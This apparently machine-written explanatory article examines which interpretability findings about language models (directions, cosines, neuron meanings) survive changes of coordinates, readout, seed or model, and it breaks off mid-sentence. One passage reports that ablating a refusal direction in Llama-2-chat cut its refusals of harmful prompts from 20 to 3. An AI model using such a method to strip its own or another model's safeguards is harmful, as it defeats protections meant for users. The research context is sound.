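# Which interpretability claims survive a change of basis or readout

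## Directions, readouts and the kinds of claim made about them

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. They often treat the network's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for directions that match concepts such as truth, refusal or positive feeling. They then report the directions, the angles between them, how words rank along them, or how the model's text changes when someone pushes the internal state along them. Some of these findings would change in other coordinates, with another extraction method or in a retrained network, and papers do not always make clear which ones.

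Early experiments on sentiment provide a simple example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single direction inside GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, separates positive from negative film reviews. They gave the model templated reviews that began "I thought this movie was" and contained either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated".

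### The basic objects

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, treated as a vector. For example, the words "incredible" and "horrible" produce different vectors at each layer.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream that every layer reads from and adds to. Later layers receive whatever an early layer has computed about the tone of a review through this vector, so researchers usually look for sentiment there.

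A basis is the set of axes used to write an activation as a list of numbers. Rotating the axes gives the same activation different numbers, much as rotating a map's grid gives a town different coordinates. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment was spread across many axes of GPT-2's residual stream.

A direction is a unit vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. Multiply an activation *h* entry by entry with a sentiment direction *u*, add up the products, and the result *u·h* is a single score for that token, high for praise and low for complaint. The simplest way to find such a direction is the difference of means, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) writes as

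*u* = (mean activation over texts with the concept) − (mean activation over texts without it),

after which one can divide by the length to get a unit vector.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The probe of Tigges and colleagues estimates the probability that a review is positive as 1/(1 + e^(−*w·h*)), and training adjusts the weights *w* until the estimates fit the labels. The vector *w*, rescaled to length one, is a second candidate for the sentiment direction.

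A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change what the model does. An activation *h* becomes *h* + *cv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *c* sets the strength. When Tigges and colleagues added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction while the model continued a glowing review, the continuations became more hostile but stayed mostly coherent. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values, points out that steering takes far less compute than fine-tuning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

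A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: *h* ≈ *b* + *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + …, with most of the coefficients *x* at zero. It is trained without labels, so someone has to read the texts that activate each dictionary entry to find out what the entry represents. A dictionary trained on film reviews might contain one entry for praise and one for complaint, or a dozen for finer shades of praise.

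Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It equals *u·v* divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Tigges and colleagues used five methods to fit the sentiment direction in GPT-2's first layer. The directions from the probe and the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.991. The lowest similarity, 0.726, was between a direction from clustering the activations into two groups and one trained for its effect on the model's output. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the five. They concluded that all five were noisy approximations of one direction, which is reasonable given the 0.991 but less well supported by the 0.726.

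### Four changes a finding can meet

After someone finds a sentiment direction, the coordinate system can change while the network computes exactly what it did before. Let *W* be the matrix that the next layer applies to the activation *h*, so that it receives *Wh*. If *D* is any invertible matrix, and we replace *h* with *Dh* and *W* with *WD*⁻¹, the next layer receives *WD*⁻¹*Dh* = *Wh* for every input. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) gives this proof. For example, an activation (3, 1) and a matrix (2, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5. If we stretch the first axis by two and compensate in the matrix, they become (6, 1) and (1, −1), which also give 5. But the stretch changes the cosine between (3, 1) and (1, 3) from 0.6 to 0.68.

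No test of inputs and outputs can tell the two versions apart. Once we know which matrices *D* the architecture permits, we can use algebra to work out whether a finding holds in both. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this with rotations on a 200-million-parameter transformer whose normalisation step they had altered to treat all rotated axes alike. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's error changed by a tiny amount, much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

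"Readout" here means the whole procedure that turns activations into a finding: the layer, the token position, any averaging over tokens (pooling), and the final probe, dictionary or projection. Changing the readout leaves the network unchanged, but two readouts are not guaranteed to agree. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the difference between a positive and a negative text lies along a common sentiment direction. In Llama, the share of squared length was typically 0.188 when they averaged over all tokens and 0.244 when they used only the last one. Readouts can disagree more than this. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted one set of emotion directions from passages that a model reads and another from text that it generates. The distances between emotions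 in the two sets correlated at 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B and at only 0.091 in Mistral 7B.

Training a model with a new seed means repeating the run with the same architecture and data but different random choices, such as the starting weights, so the final weights differ. Seeds also affect the readout. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights too, so two of them trained on the same model may learn different dictionaries.

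A new model differs in architecture, size or training data. Researchers often cannot compare vectors across models entry by entry because the vectors differ in length. In Jeong's set of models, they range from 1,152 to 4,096 entries. Researchers instead compare tables of distances or similarities among the same items, using methods such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA). For 21 emotions in five families of small language models, Jeong found correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 among such distance tables.

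Evidence that a claim holds across readouts, seeds or models is empirical and comes from a sample. Agreement among five seeds gives reason to expect a sixth to agree, but doesn't prove that it will. Someone who wants to understand only a single trained model may not need such evidence. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept that the geometry of one set of weights is a fact about those weights. But they argue that anyone who attributes the geometry to something more general than that training run needs evidence that it is stable across seeds and training runs, and that researchers rarely supply it.

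### Absolute, relational and functional claims

These changes affect findings differently, so it helps to sort findings by the type of claim involved. An absolute claim concerns a particular coordinate, direction or numerical value. One example is that the cosine between the probe and the difference of means is 0.991. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another absolute claim is that the axis along which those vectors vary most accounts for 26 percent of their variance.

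A relational claim concerns how represented items relate to one another, as in a ranking, a list of nearest neighbours or a clustering. Tigges and colleagues ordered tokens from web text by their score on the sentiment direction, divided the range into 20 bins and had GPT-4 label a sample from each. The words were mostly negative at one end and mostly positive at the other, with neutral words in the wide middle. Among the emotion vectors, fear was close to anxiety, joy to excitement and sadness to grief.

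Functional claims are about what a readout or an intervention achieves. When Tigges and colleagues removed the part of a model's activations along the sentiment direction, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying a standard set of film-review sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They then steered the model on the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

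Both papers thus make all three kinds of claim about the same vectors, as is common, and evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence for another. If one rewrites a network in stretched coordinates and adjusts the probe's weights to match, the probe will classify every review exactly as before, so the functional claim holds. But the probe's cosine with the difference of means may no longer be 0.991, in which case the absolute claim fails.

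A relational claim can still be arbitrary. A list of nearest neighbours, for example, usually comes from cosines, so it can be arbitrary wherever they are. Treating relational claims as safe and absolute claims as unsafe is a reasonable first guess, but an older field that had the same problem with numbers offers a better rule.

### A test from measurement theory

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members debated for seven years and did not agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that they really disagreed about the meaning of "measurement". Numbers can represent things under different rules, and for each rule one can ask which changes to the numbers keep the scale fit for its purpose. Stevens distinguished four types of scale.

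| Scale | Permissible change | Example | Statistic that becomes usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts | mode |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | median |
| Interval | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | mean |
| Ratio | *x* → *ax*, with *a* positive | length | coefficient of variation |

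Temperature shows why the type matters. If yesterday's high was 10°C and today's is 20°C, today is warmer on both the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but the ratio of the two highs changes. It is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit, where the highs are 50 and 68. Calling today "twice as hot" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the idea into a definition: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under all admissible changes of scale. In their examples, some exact numerical claims pass this test and some comparisons fail it. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and this ratio is the same in Celsius. The comparison "the highs of two days add up to more than the high of a third" is true for readings of 1, 2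 and 2, since 1 + 2 > 2, but it becomes false if the zero point moves by one degree and the readings become 0, 1 and 1.

The same test applies to neural networks. A claim survives a set of changes if none of them affects whether it is true. Because a claim can survive one set and not another, it must specify the set. For example, a cosine of 0.6 between two directions survives every rotation of the axes and every uniform rescaling, but not every stretch. Yao and colleagues formalize this requirement by having a complete claim specify the mathematical object, the procedure that produces it, the property asserted of it, and the transformations that count as mere redescription.

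Common procedures can fail this test without anyone noticing. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) examined parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many independent components a set of activations contains. The method compares the data with copies in which each column of numbers has been shuffled separately, and the columns depend on the basis. In a control that isolated this effect, Karasan changed only the coordinates, leaving the model's function intact, and the component count changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases.

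No two training runs give the same cosine to the last decimal, so a claim that covers different seeds or models cannot require exact constancy. Suppes and Zinnes had a similar problem with scales that are only approximately fixed, and they replaced exact equations with equations that hold within a stated error. An interpretability claim can likewise state a range, such as "between 0.55 and 0.65 in every run", and then be tested on runs that were not used to choose the range.

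A claim can survive a change of basis or readout and still be false. A false claim such as "Yesterday was the warmer day" is false in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it passes the test of Suppes and Zinnes. The test also doesn't correct a bad instrument. Stevens warned that measurement is never better than the operations behind it. A probe that detects exclamation marks instead of sentiment will still do so in any coordinates.

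A claim can also survive because it asserts very little. Yao and colleagues observe that anyone can make a claim pass by weakening it or by shrinking the set of changes it is tested against, and they measure a claim's strength by the largest set it survives. But few claims survive if the set is too large. The LessWrong post *coordinate free interpretability theory* considers allowing every smooth reversible change of coordinates, including curved ones. Only the rank of the map between layers (roughly, how many independent quantities pass through it) and some topological facts would remain. Even sparsity would not survive, because some choice of coordinates will always make a layer look sparse.

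A functional claim can also succeed without singling out one mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. The paper raises the option of requiring only that an explanation predict or control the network. That standard is workable, but more than one explanation can meet it.

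The arrangement of the emotion vectors relative to one another has a similar limitation. It was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a simple text-embedding model applied to the same stories might well produce the same arrangement. The sentiment direction is also robust but captures only part of the difference between positive and negative texts. Du and colleagues wrote matched positive and negative accounts of 221 events in eight styles and estimated a shared direction from some of the events. On held-out events, the average positive-negative difference had median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 with that direction across Llama, Mistral and Gemma. For individual pairs of texts, removing the direction still left 83 to 91 percent of the length of the difference, and part of what remained varied systematically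 with tone and intended audience.

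## Basis changes that leave a transformer's outputs the same

Cain's proof concerns one activation and the one matrix that reads it. A transformer has dozens of matrices that read from the residual stream and dozens more that write to it, with normalisation steps and nonlinear functions in between. A change of coordinates must be compatible with all of these for the old and new weights to compute the same outputs.

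### How weights absorb a change of coordinates

Suppose we want to turn every residual stream vector *h* into *Gh*, where *G* is an invertible matrix, without changing the model's outputs. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, sorts a transformer's weight matrices into those that read from the stream and those that write to it. The reading matrices produce the inputs to each attention head and to each MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes one token at a time). The writing matrices add the results back to the stream. Three substitutions are enough:

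- each token's starting vector *e* becomes *Ge*;
- each matrix *R* that reads from the stream becomes *RG*⁻¹;
- each matrix *O* that writes to the stream becomes *GO*, and any constant *b* that comes with it becomes *Gb*.

The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer receives *Gh* instead of *h*, but its reading matrices still give *Rh*, as in Cain's proof. Attention patterns and MLP activations depend only on these results, so they don't change either. If the layer's internal result is *a*, the layer now adds *GOa* to the stream instead of *Oa*. The stream becomes *Gh* + *GOa* = *G*(*h* + *Oa*), which is the old vector in the new coordinates. The second layer therefore also receives its old input multiplied by *G*, and the same argument applies to it and every later layer. The matrix that scores possible next tokens also reads from the stream, and it cancels the last *G*.

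We can check this by hand with a stream of two numbers. Suppose a token starts at (3, 1). An MLP unit reads it with weights (2, −1), gets 5, and writes back 5 × (0.2, 0.4) = (1, 2), so the stream becomes (4, 3). The output weights (1, 1) then give a score of 7. Now apply *G*, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), to the token's starting vector and to all the weights. The token starts at (−1, 3), and the unit reads it with (1, 2) and again gets 5. It writes back (−2, 1), so the stream becomes (−3, 4), and the output weights (−1, 1) again give 7.

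All layers must share the same *G*, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and both must be in the same coordinates for the sum to make sense. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that each layer could have its own rotation only if every one of these residual connections included an extra matrix.

### What normalisation lets through

If only linear maps touched the stream, any invertible *G* would pass. But nearly every current model normalises a vector before a layer reads it. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a trained number γ, its gain:

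RMSNorm(*h*)ᵢ = γᵢ*h*ᵢ / √(mean of all *h*ⱼ²).

The denominator in the normalization step depends only on the vector's length, so rotations and reflections leave it unchanged. Stretching the space along one axis can change the output, because it lengthens some vectors more than others. Multiplying the whole residual stream by a positive constant has no effect after normalization, because the division cancels the constant.

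The gains then rule out most rotations. Gains of 1 and 2 amount to a matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same operation needs a matrix with 1.5 in both diagonal places and 0.5 or −0.5 in the other two, and two gains can't represent those off-diagonal numbers. Swapping the axes only requires swapping the gains, and flipping an axis requires no change to them, because a gain multiplies −3 and 3 by the same factor.

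Sweeney proves that if no two coordinates have identical gains in every normalisation step, the only rotations or reflections that leave the outputs the same are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of any subset of them. In five public checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights), Sweeney found that some coordinates had identical gains in individual steps, but no two had identical gains in every step.

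GPT-2 and BERT use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry. The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and becomes (1, −1). Flipping its first sign gives (−3, 1), which has a mean of −1 and becomes (−2, 2), whereas flipping the first sign of (1, −1) gives (−1, −1). LayerNorm therefore allows reordering the coordinates and, at most, flipping every sign at once. With two coordinates, that leaves four transformations, compared with eight for RMSNorm.

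To check the theorem numerically, Sweeney randomly relabelled seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and BERT. No output score changed by more than 0.00013, which is rounding error. When Sweeney applied independent sign flips to GPT-2, which should change the outputs of a model with LayerNorm, the error reached 105.8.

One can restore the rotations by multiplying the gains, which in these models come just before a reading matrix, into that matrix and setting them all to 1. RMSNorm then commutes with every rotation. SliceGPT and QuaRot, two methods for compressing language models, use this step. It also explains why Elhage and colleagues altered the normalisation step before they rotated their model. Van Nierop shows that under LayerNorm a rotation must also leave the vector of all ones fixed, because subtracting the mean removes that direction.

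The size of the symmetry group depends on whether we count a model with folded gains as the same model. Both versions give the same output for every input, so someone who cares only about what the network computes has to accept all the rotations as symmetries. A signed permutation renumbers coordinate 17 and perhaps flips its sign, but a general rotation spreads it over thousands of coordinates, so a top-10 list has no counterpart in the new basis.

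### Freedom inside the MLP and the attention head

The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle, called hidden units or neurons, are the MLP's own coordinates. We can reorder them without changing the output if we reorder the rows and columns of the two matrices to match.

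We can't rotate an MLP's hidden units without changing its output. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the inputs (1, −1) of two hidden units into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on choosing better axes for compressed models, describes the same problem. The second matrix can absorb the inverse of a rotation, but the weights before the nonlinearity can't fully supply the rotation.

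In Llama and Qwen models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, only one of which (the gate) passes through the nonlinear function. As *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out, we can multiply the other number by any nonzero constant and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the model's output. A neuron with an activation of 8 could have an activation of 0.8 or −8 in an equivalent model, so ranking neurons by raw activation is arbitrary in these models. The rescaling doesn't change the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is its activation times its outgoing weights.

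An attention head allows a much wider range of basis changes. It takes a query vector *q* from one token and a key vector *k* from another, and their dot product determines how much the first token attends to the second. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *q* with *Aq* and *k* with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*k* leaves the dot product unchanged. The head also passes along value vectors, which another matrix writes to the stream. Multiplying the value vectors by any invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged if the inverse is applied before that second matrix. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both changes, along with reordering the heads. In GPT-2, van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters, or 1.3 percent of the total, and about four-fifths of them come from inside the heads.

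Rotary position encoding removes most of the freedom to change the basis of queries and keys. It encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its query and key through angles proportional to that position. The dot product of *q* and *k* then includes a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, and *A* cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that *A* can still rotate and scale each pair but can't mix pairs. For a head with 128 entries, this leaves 64 angles and 64 scale factors in place of 16,384 free numbers. The freedom to change the basis of the values is unaffected. van Nierop's count of 201 million redundant parameters for LLaMA leaves out this restriction, so it is too high by about 83 million.

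| Part of the model | What limits the change | What leaves the outputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream without normalisation | nothing | any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | mean subtraction and separate gains | reordering, with all signs flipped or none |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | separate gains | reordering and any sign flips |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | the vector's length | any rotation or reflection |
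| MLP neurons, ungated | a nonlinearity on each neuron | reordering (with ReLU, also positive rescaling) |
| MLP neurons, gated | a nonlinearity on each gate | reordering and any nonzero rescaling |
| Values in a head | nothing | any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys in a head | their dot product | any invertible matrix, with its inverse transpose on the keys |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | rotations that depend on position | turning and rescaling within each pair |

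Even simple rescaling can change a ranking of attention heads. Multiplying one head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves its attention pattern the same, but the gradient of the query weights shrinks tenfold and that of the key weights grows tenfold. A researcher who ranks heads by the size of these gradients, to find the ones that matter most for a task, may therefore get a different order although the network's outputs are unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* reports this problem, a clear case of a relational claim that fails under an exact symmetry.

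### Cosines survive and coordinate names do not

If *G* is a rotation or a reflection, *Gu*·*Gv* = *u*·*v* for any two vectors *u* and *v*. Every exact symmetry of a normalised model therefore preserves cosines in the residual stream, along with the neighbour lists and clusters that researchers compute from them. The cosine between two value vectors inside a head can change, because any invertible change of basis there leaves the model's outputs the same.

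In a relabelled GPT-2, the sentiment probe and the difference of means would still have a cosine of 0.991, but a claim that the sentiment direction has its largest entry at coordinate 138 would become false. Both claims are absolute, so knowing that a claim is absolute isn't enough to tell whether it survives.

Sweeney proposes that anyone who publishes coordinate numbers audit them by relabelling the model with an exact symmetry, confirming that the outputs stay the same, and comparing the reported coordinates before and after mapping them back. Sweeney ran this audit in four models on attribution scores, which multiply each activation by its gradient to estimate how much it matters. The top-10 lists from the original and relabelled models shared no coordinates before mapping back and all 10 afterwards. For three steering vectors in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the average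 overlap was between 0 and 0.05 out of 10, while the measured steering effects differed by less than 0.00003. Two sets of 10 coordinates chosen at random from 2,048 would share about 0.05 on average (10 × 10 / 2,048).

The audit also covered a well-known finding by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-chat by subtracting its mean activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. When Sweeney repeated their procedure and removed the direction it selected, the model refused 3 of 20 harmful prompts, down from all 20. At the original layer and token position, Sweeney's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.984 with the published one. Relabelling the coordinates scrambled the vector's ten largest, and reversing the relabelling restored all ten.

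These audits confirm the algebra on real code. They don't show that coordinate lists are unreliable in ordinary use, because nobody relabels a published model at random. Everyone who downloads Llama-2 gets the same file with the same numbering, so a list of coordinates in that file is reproducible, but using the list on another model is a problem.

A further experiment shows how much the signs matter in such a move. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, that raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at classifying film-review sentences from 0.525 to 0.945. Sweeney then changed the order and signs of the base model's coordinates and attached the adapter. Accuracy was 0.622 with the adapter unadjusted, and 0.944 with both order and signs corrected. Correcting only the order gave 0.523, no better than without an adapter, because about half of the entries then had the wrong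 sign, which leaves a typical vector almost perpendicular to the correct one.

### Matching coordinates between trained models

Two naturally trained models compute different functions, so no theorem guarantees that a signed permutation relates them. Sweeney looked for one by running the same text through both models and pairing coordinates with strongly correlated activations. The pairing must use the absolute value of the correlation because a coordinate's true partner may have the opposite sign. On 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with a known relabelling, absolute correlations recovered all of the pairs, compared with just under 50 percent for raw correlations.

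Models with a common ancestor keep the same coordinate numbering. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the version its developers trained further on mathematics, 96.2 percent of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions, all of them did. The numbering also reveals ancestry. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from the mathematics model, and all of its coordinates matched that model's coordinates with the same numbers. The share was 91.5 percent against a sibling trained on code and 0.2 percent against the previous generation, Qwen2-1.5B.

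Few coordinates match between models from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney counted a match only when a coordinate had the same partner, with the same sign, on encyclopedia text, maths problems and code. That gave 28 matches among 896 coordinates (3.1 percent) between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 15 among 1,536 (1.0 percent) between the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, and 10 among 2,048 (0.5 percent) between two TinyLlama runs. A signed permutation of the whole stream, fitted on the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, predicted held-out activations worse than guessing their average. A regression that could mix coordinates freely explained 47 percent of the variance, so the two models have a good deal in common, but hardly any of it lines up coordinate by coordinate.

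The few surviving pairs seem to be real. Sweeney shifted one coordinate by eight standard deviations in Qwen2-0.5B, shifted its partner in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and correlated the resulting changes in the two models' outputs. For the ten pairs with opposite signs, the mean correlation was 0.185 with the fitted sign, −0.010 without it, and 0.022 for a random coordinate. The first correlation is still weak, so even the best-matched coordinates have only partly similar effects.

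The figures of 0.5 to 3.1 percent may understate the correspondence. Sweeney also relabelled the coordinates of each of a set of Qwen2.5-1.5B copies before fine-tuning them, so a perfect match existed and was known. Matching the fine-tuned models directly, with about 500 tokens of text, recovered 60.3 percent of the coordinates on average. On one easier pair, more text raised recovery from 28 to 100 percent. A strict filter on noisy matches will miss some true ones, but probably too few to support the idea that coordinate 17 means the same thing in two independently trained models.

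Sweeney trained two 10-million-parameter models on the same data from different seeds and averaged their weights in varying proportions. Such mixtures usually perform worse than either model. The worst mixture's excess error was 1.68 without matching, 0.66 after reordering, and 0.42 after reordering with sign flips. Matching therefore brought the two models closer together but did not make them interchangeable.

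### Why some axes may be special

Rotating a transformer's neurons generally changes its outputs, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The architecture therefore picks out a set of axes, and reordering the neurons only renumbers them. Training could use these axes, for instance by giving each neuron one job. If it does, studying single neurons is the right approach, but whether it does is an empirical question.

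In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether rotating a network's axes affects how easy they are to interpret. They used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which they had trained to recognise places. One hypothesis was that meaningful concepts lie in most directions, as earlier work had suggested, so random axes should be as easy to interpret as the network's own. The other was that training aligns concepts with individual units, so rotation should make the axes lose their meaning.

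"Network Dissection" examined the 256 units of a network's last convolutional layer, using images in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, it compared the places where activation was in the top 0.5 percent with the labelled areas for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4 percent of their combined area. Applying a random rotation to the 256 activations reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80 percent, and smaller rotations produced smaller falls. The rotated activations held the same information, since undoing the rotation before the next stage gives the original network.

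This is good evidence that AlexNet's own axes were better aligned with human concepts than random ones. The 4 percent threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds didn't change the qualitative results. The test could only detect concepts on their list, and AlexNet is an older vision network. The rotation also isn't a symmetry of the architecture in the sense above, because AlexNet's nonlinearity would prevent its weights from producing the rotated units. The experiment still makes the right comparison for this question, because it compares two ways of reading one network.

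The residual stream has no such nonlinearity to make its axes more meaningful than random directions, but Elhage and colleagues found that trained models still favour some coordinates. They ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update for each weight separately. Sweeney's algebra supports this, because Adam's record of squared gradients can be converted to new coordinates after a signed permutation but not after a general rotation. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training in suitably rotated coordinates is 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficient as training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. So the axes can affect training even where they don't affect what the finished network computes. A researcher may therefore find a residual coordinate that really is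 unusual in one model, even though a rotation could remove it without changing any output.

### Do neurons have meanings?

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought that language-model neurons, unlike many of AlexNet's units, were too muddled to study individually. Anthropic (2023), which popularised sparse autoencoders for language models, argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Its standard example was a vision neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

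Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that a rotation can make every neuron polysemantic while the feature directions stay perpendicular. For example, if two perpendicular features each lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. The paper therefore defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change.

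In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated jobs. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs had developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence of letters.

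Cammarata concedes that the 90 percent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The symmetries of a gated MLP don't change the figure, since reordering changes only the neurons' index numbers and a sign flip only swaps the two poles. But the figure alone can't establish that neurons are better axes than other directions. That would require grading random directions by the same standard, as Bau and colleagues did.

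Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then measured another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's error by only 2.9 percent. Given written descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons were as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, the leading alternative.

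In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the stream. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

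Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The algebra alone doesn't imply this result. All layers must use the same coordinates because they add to a common stream, but a given direction could still mean different things in early and late layers.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) questions this conclusion in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The post repeats the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Both shares are well above the 7.8 percent that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found sufficient in their Qwen model.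 Explaining a single prediction therefore takes more neurons as models grow, though this doesn't show that individual neurons are unintelligible.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, another Anthropic publication, still describe neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each one contributes to different features in different contexts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. That would fit the symmetries, since the architecture fixes the axes for the neurons but mostly leaves them free in the residual stream.

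The 2026 results make it more likely that neurons are a good set of axes within a network, at least in the models tested. They don't make a neuron's number meaningful outside that network. The neuron for "John" is number 2,760 in layer 28, but reordering the weights could give it any other number in that layer. It would then be false that neuron 2,760 adds "John", but still true that a single neuron in layer 28 does.

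A neuron's number carries over when one model is fine-tuned from another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. It found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the models. For a model trained from scratch, there is no reason to start at neuron 2,760. One would have to search for a neuron that fires in similar contexts and adds a similar word, and there may not be one.

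## Why cosine similarity depends on a choice of metric

In a normalised transformer, every exact symmetry preserves cosines in the residual stream, but some symmetries change them inside an attention head. The difference arises because the cosine formula assumes that the axes are perpendicular and that a unit has the same length along every axis. A metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product gives one of infinitely many.

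### How a stretch changes a nearest neighbour

Suppose we replace every activation *h* with *Dh*, where *D* is an invertible matrix. The dot product of two activations *u* and *v* becomes

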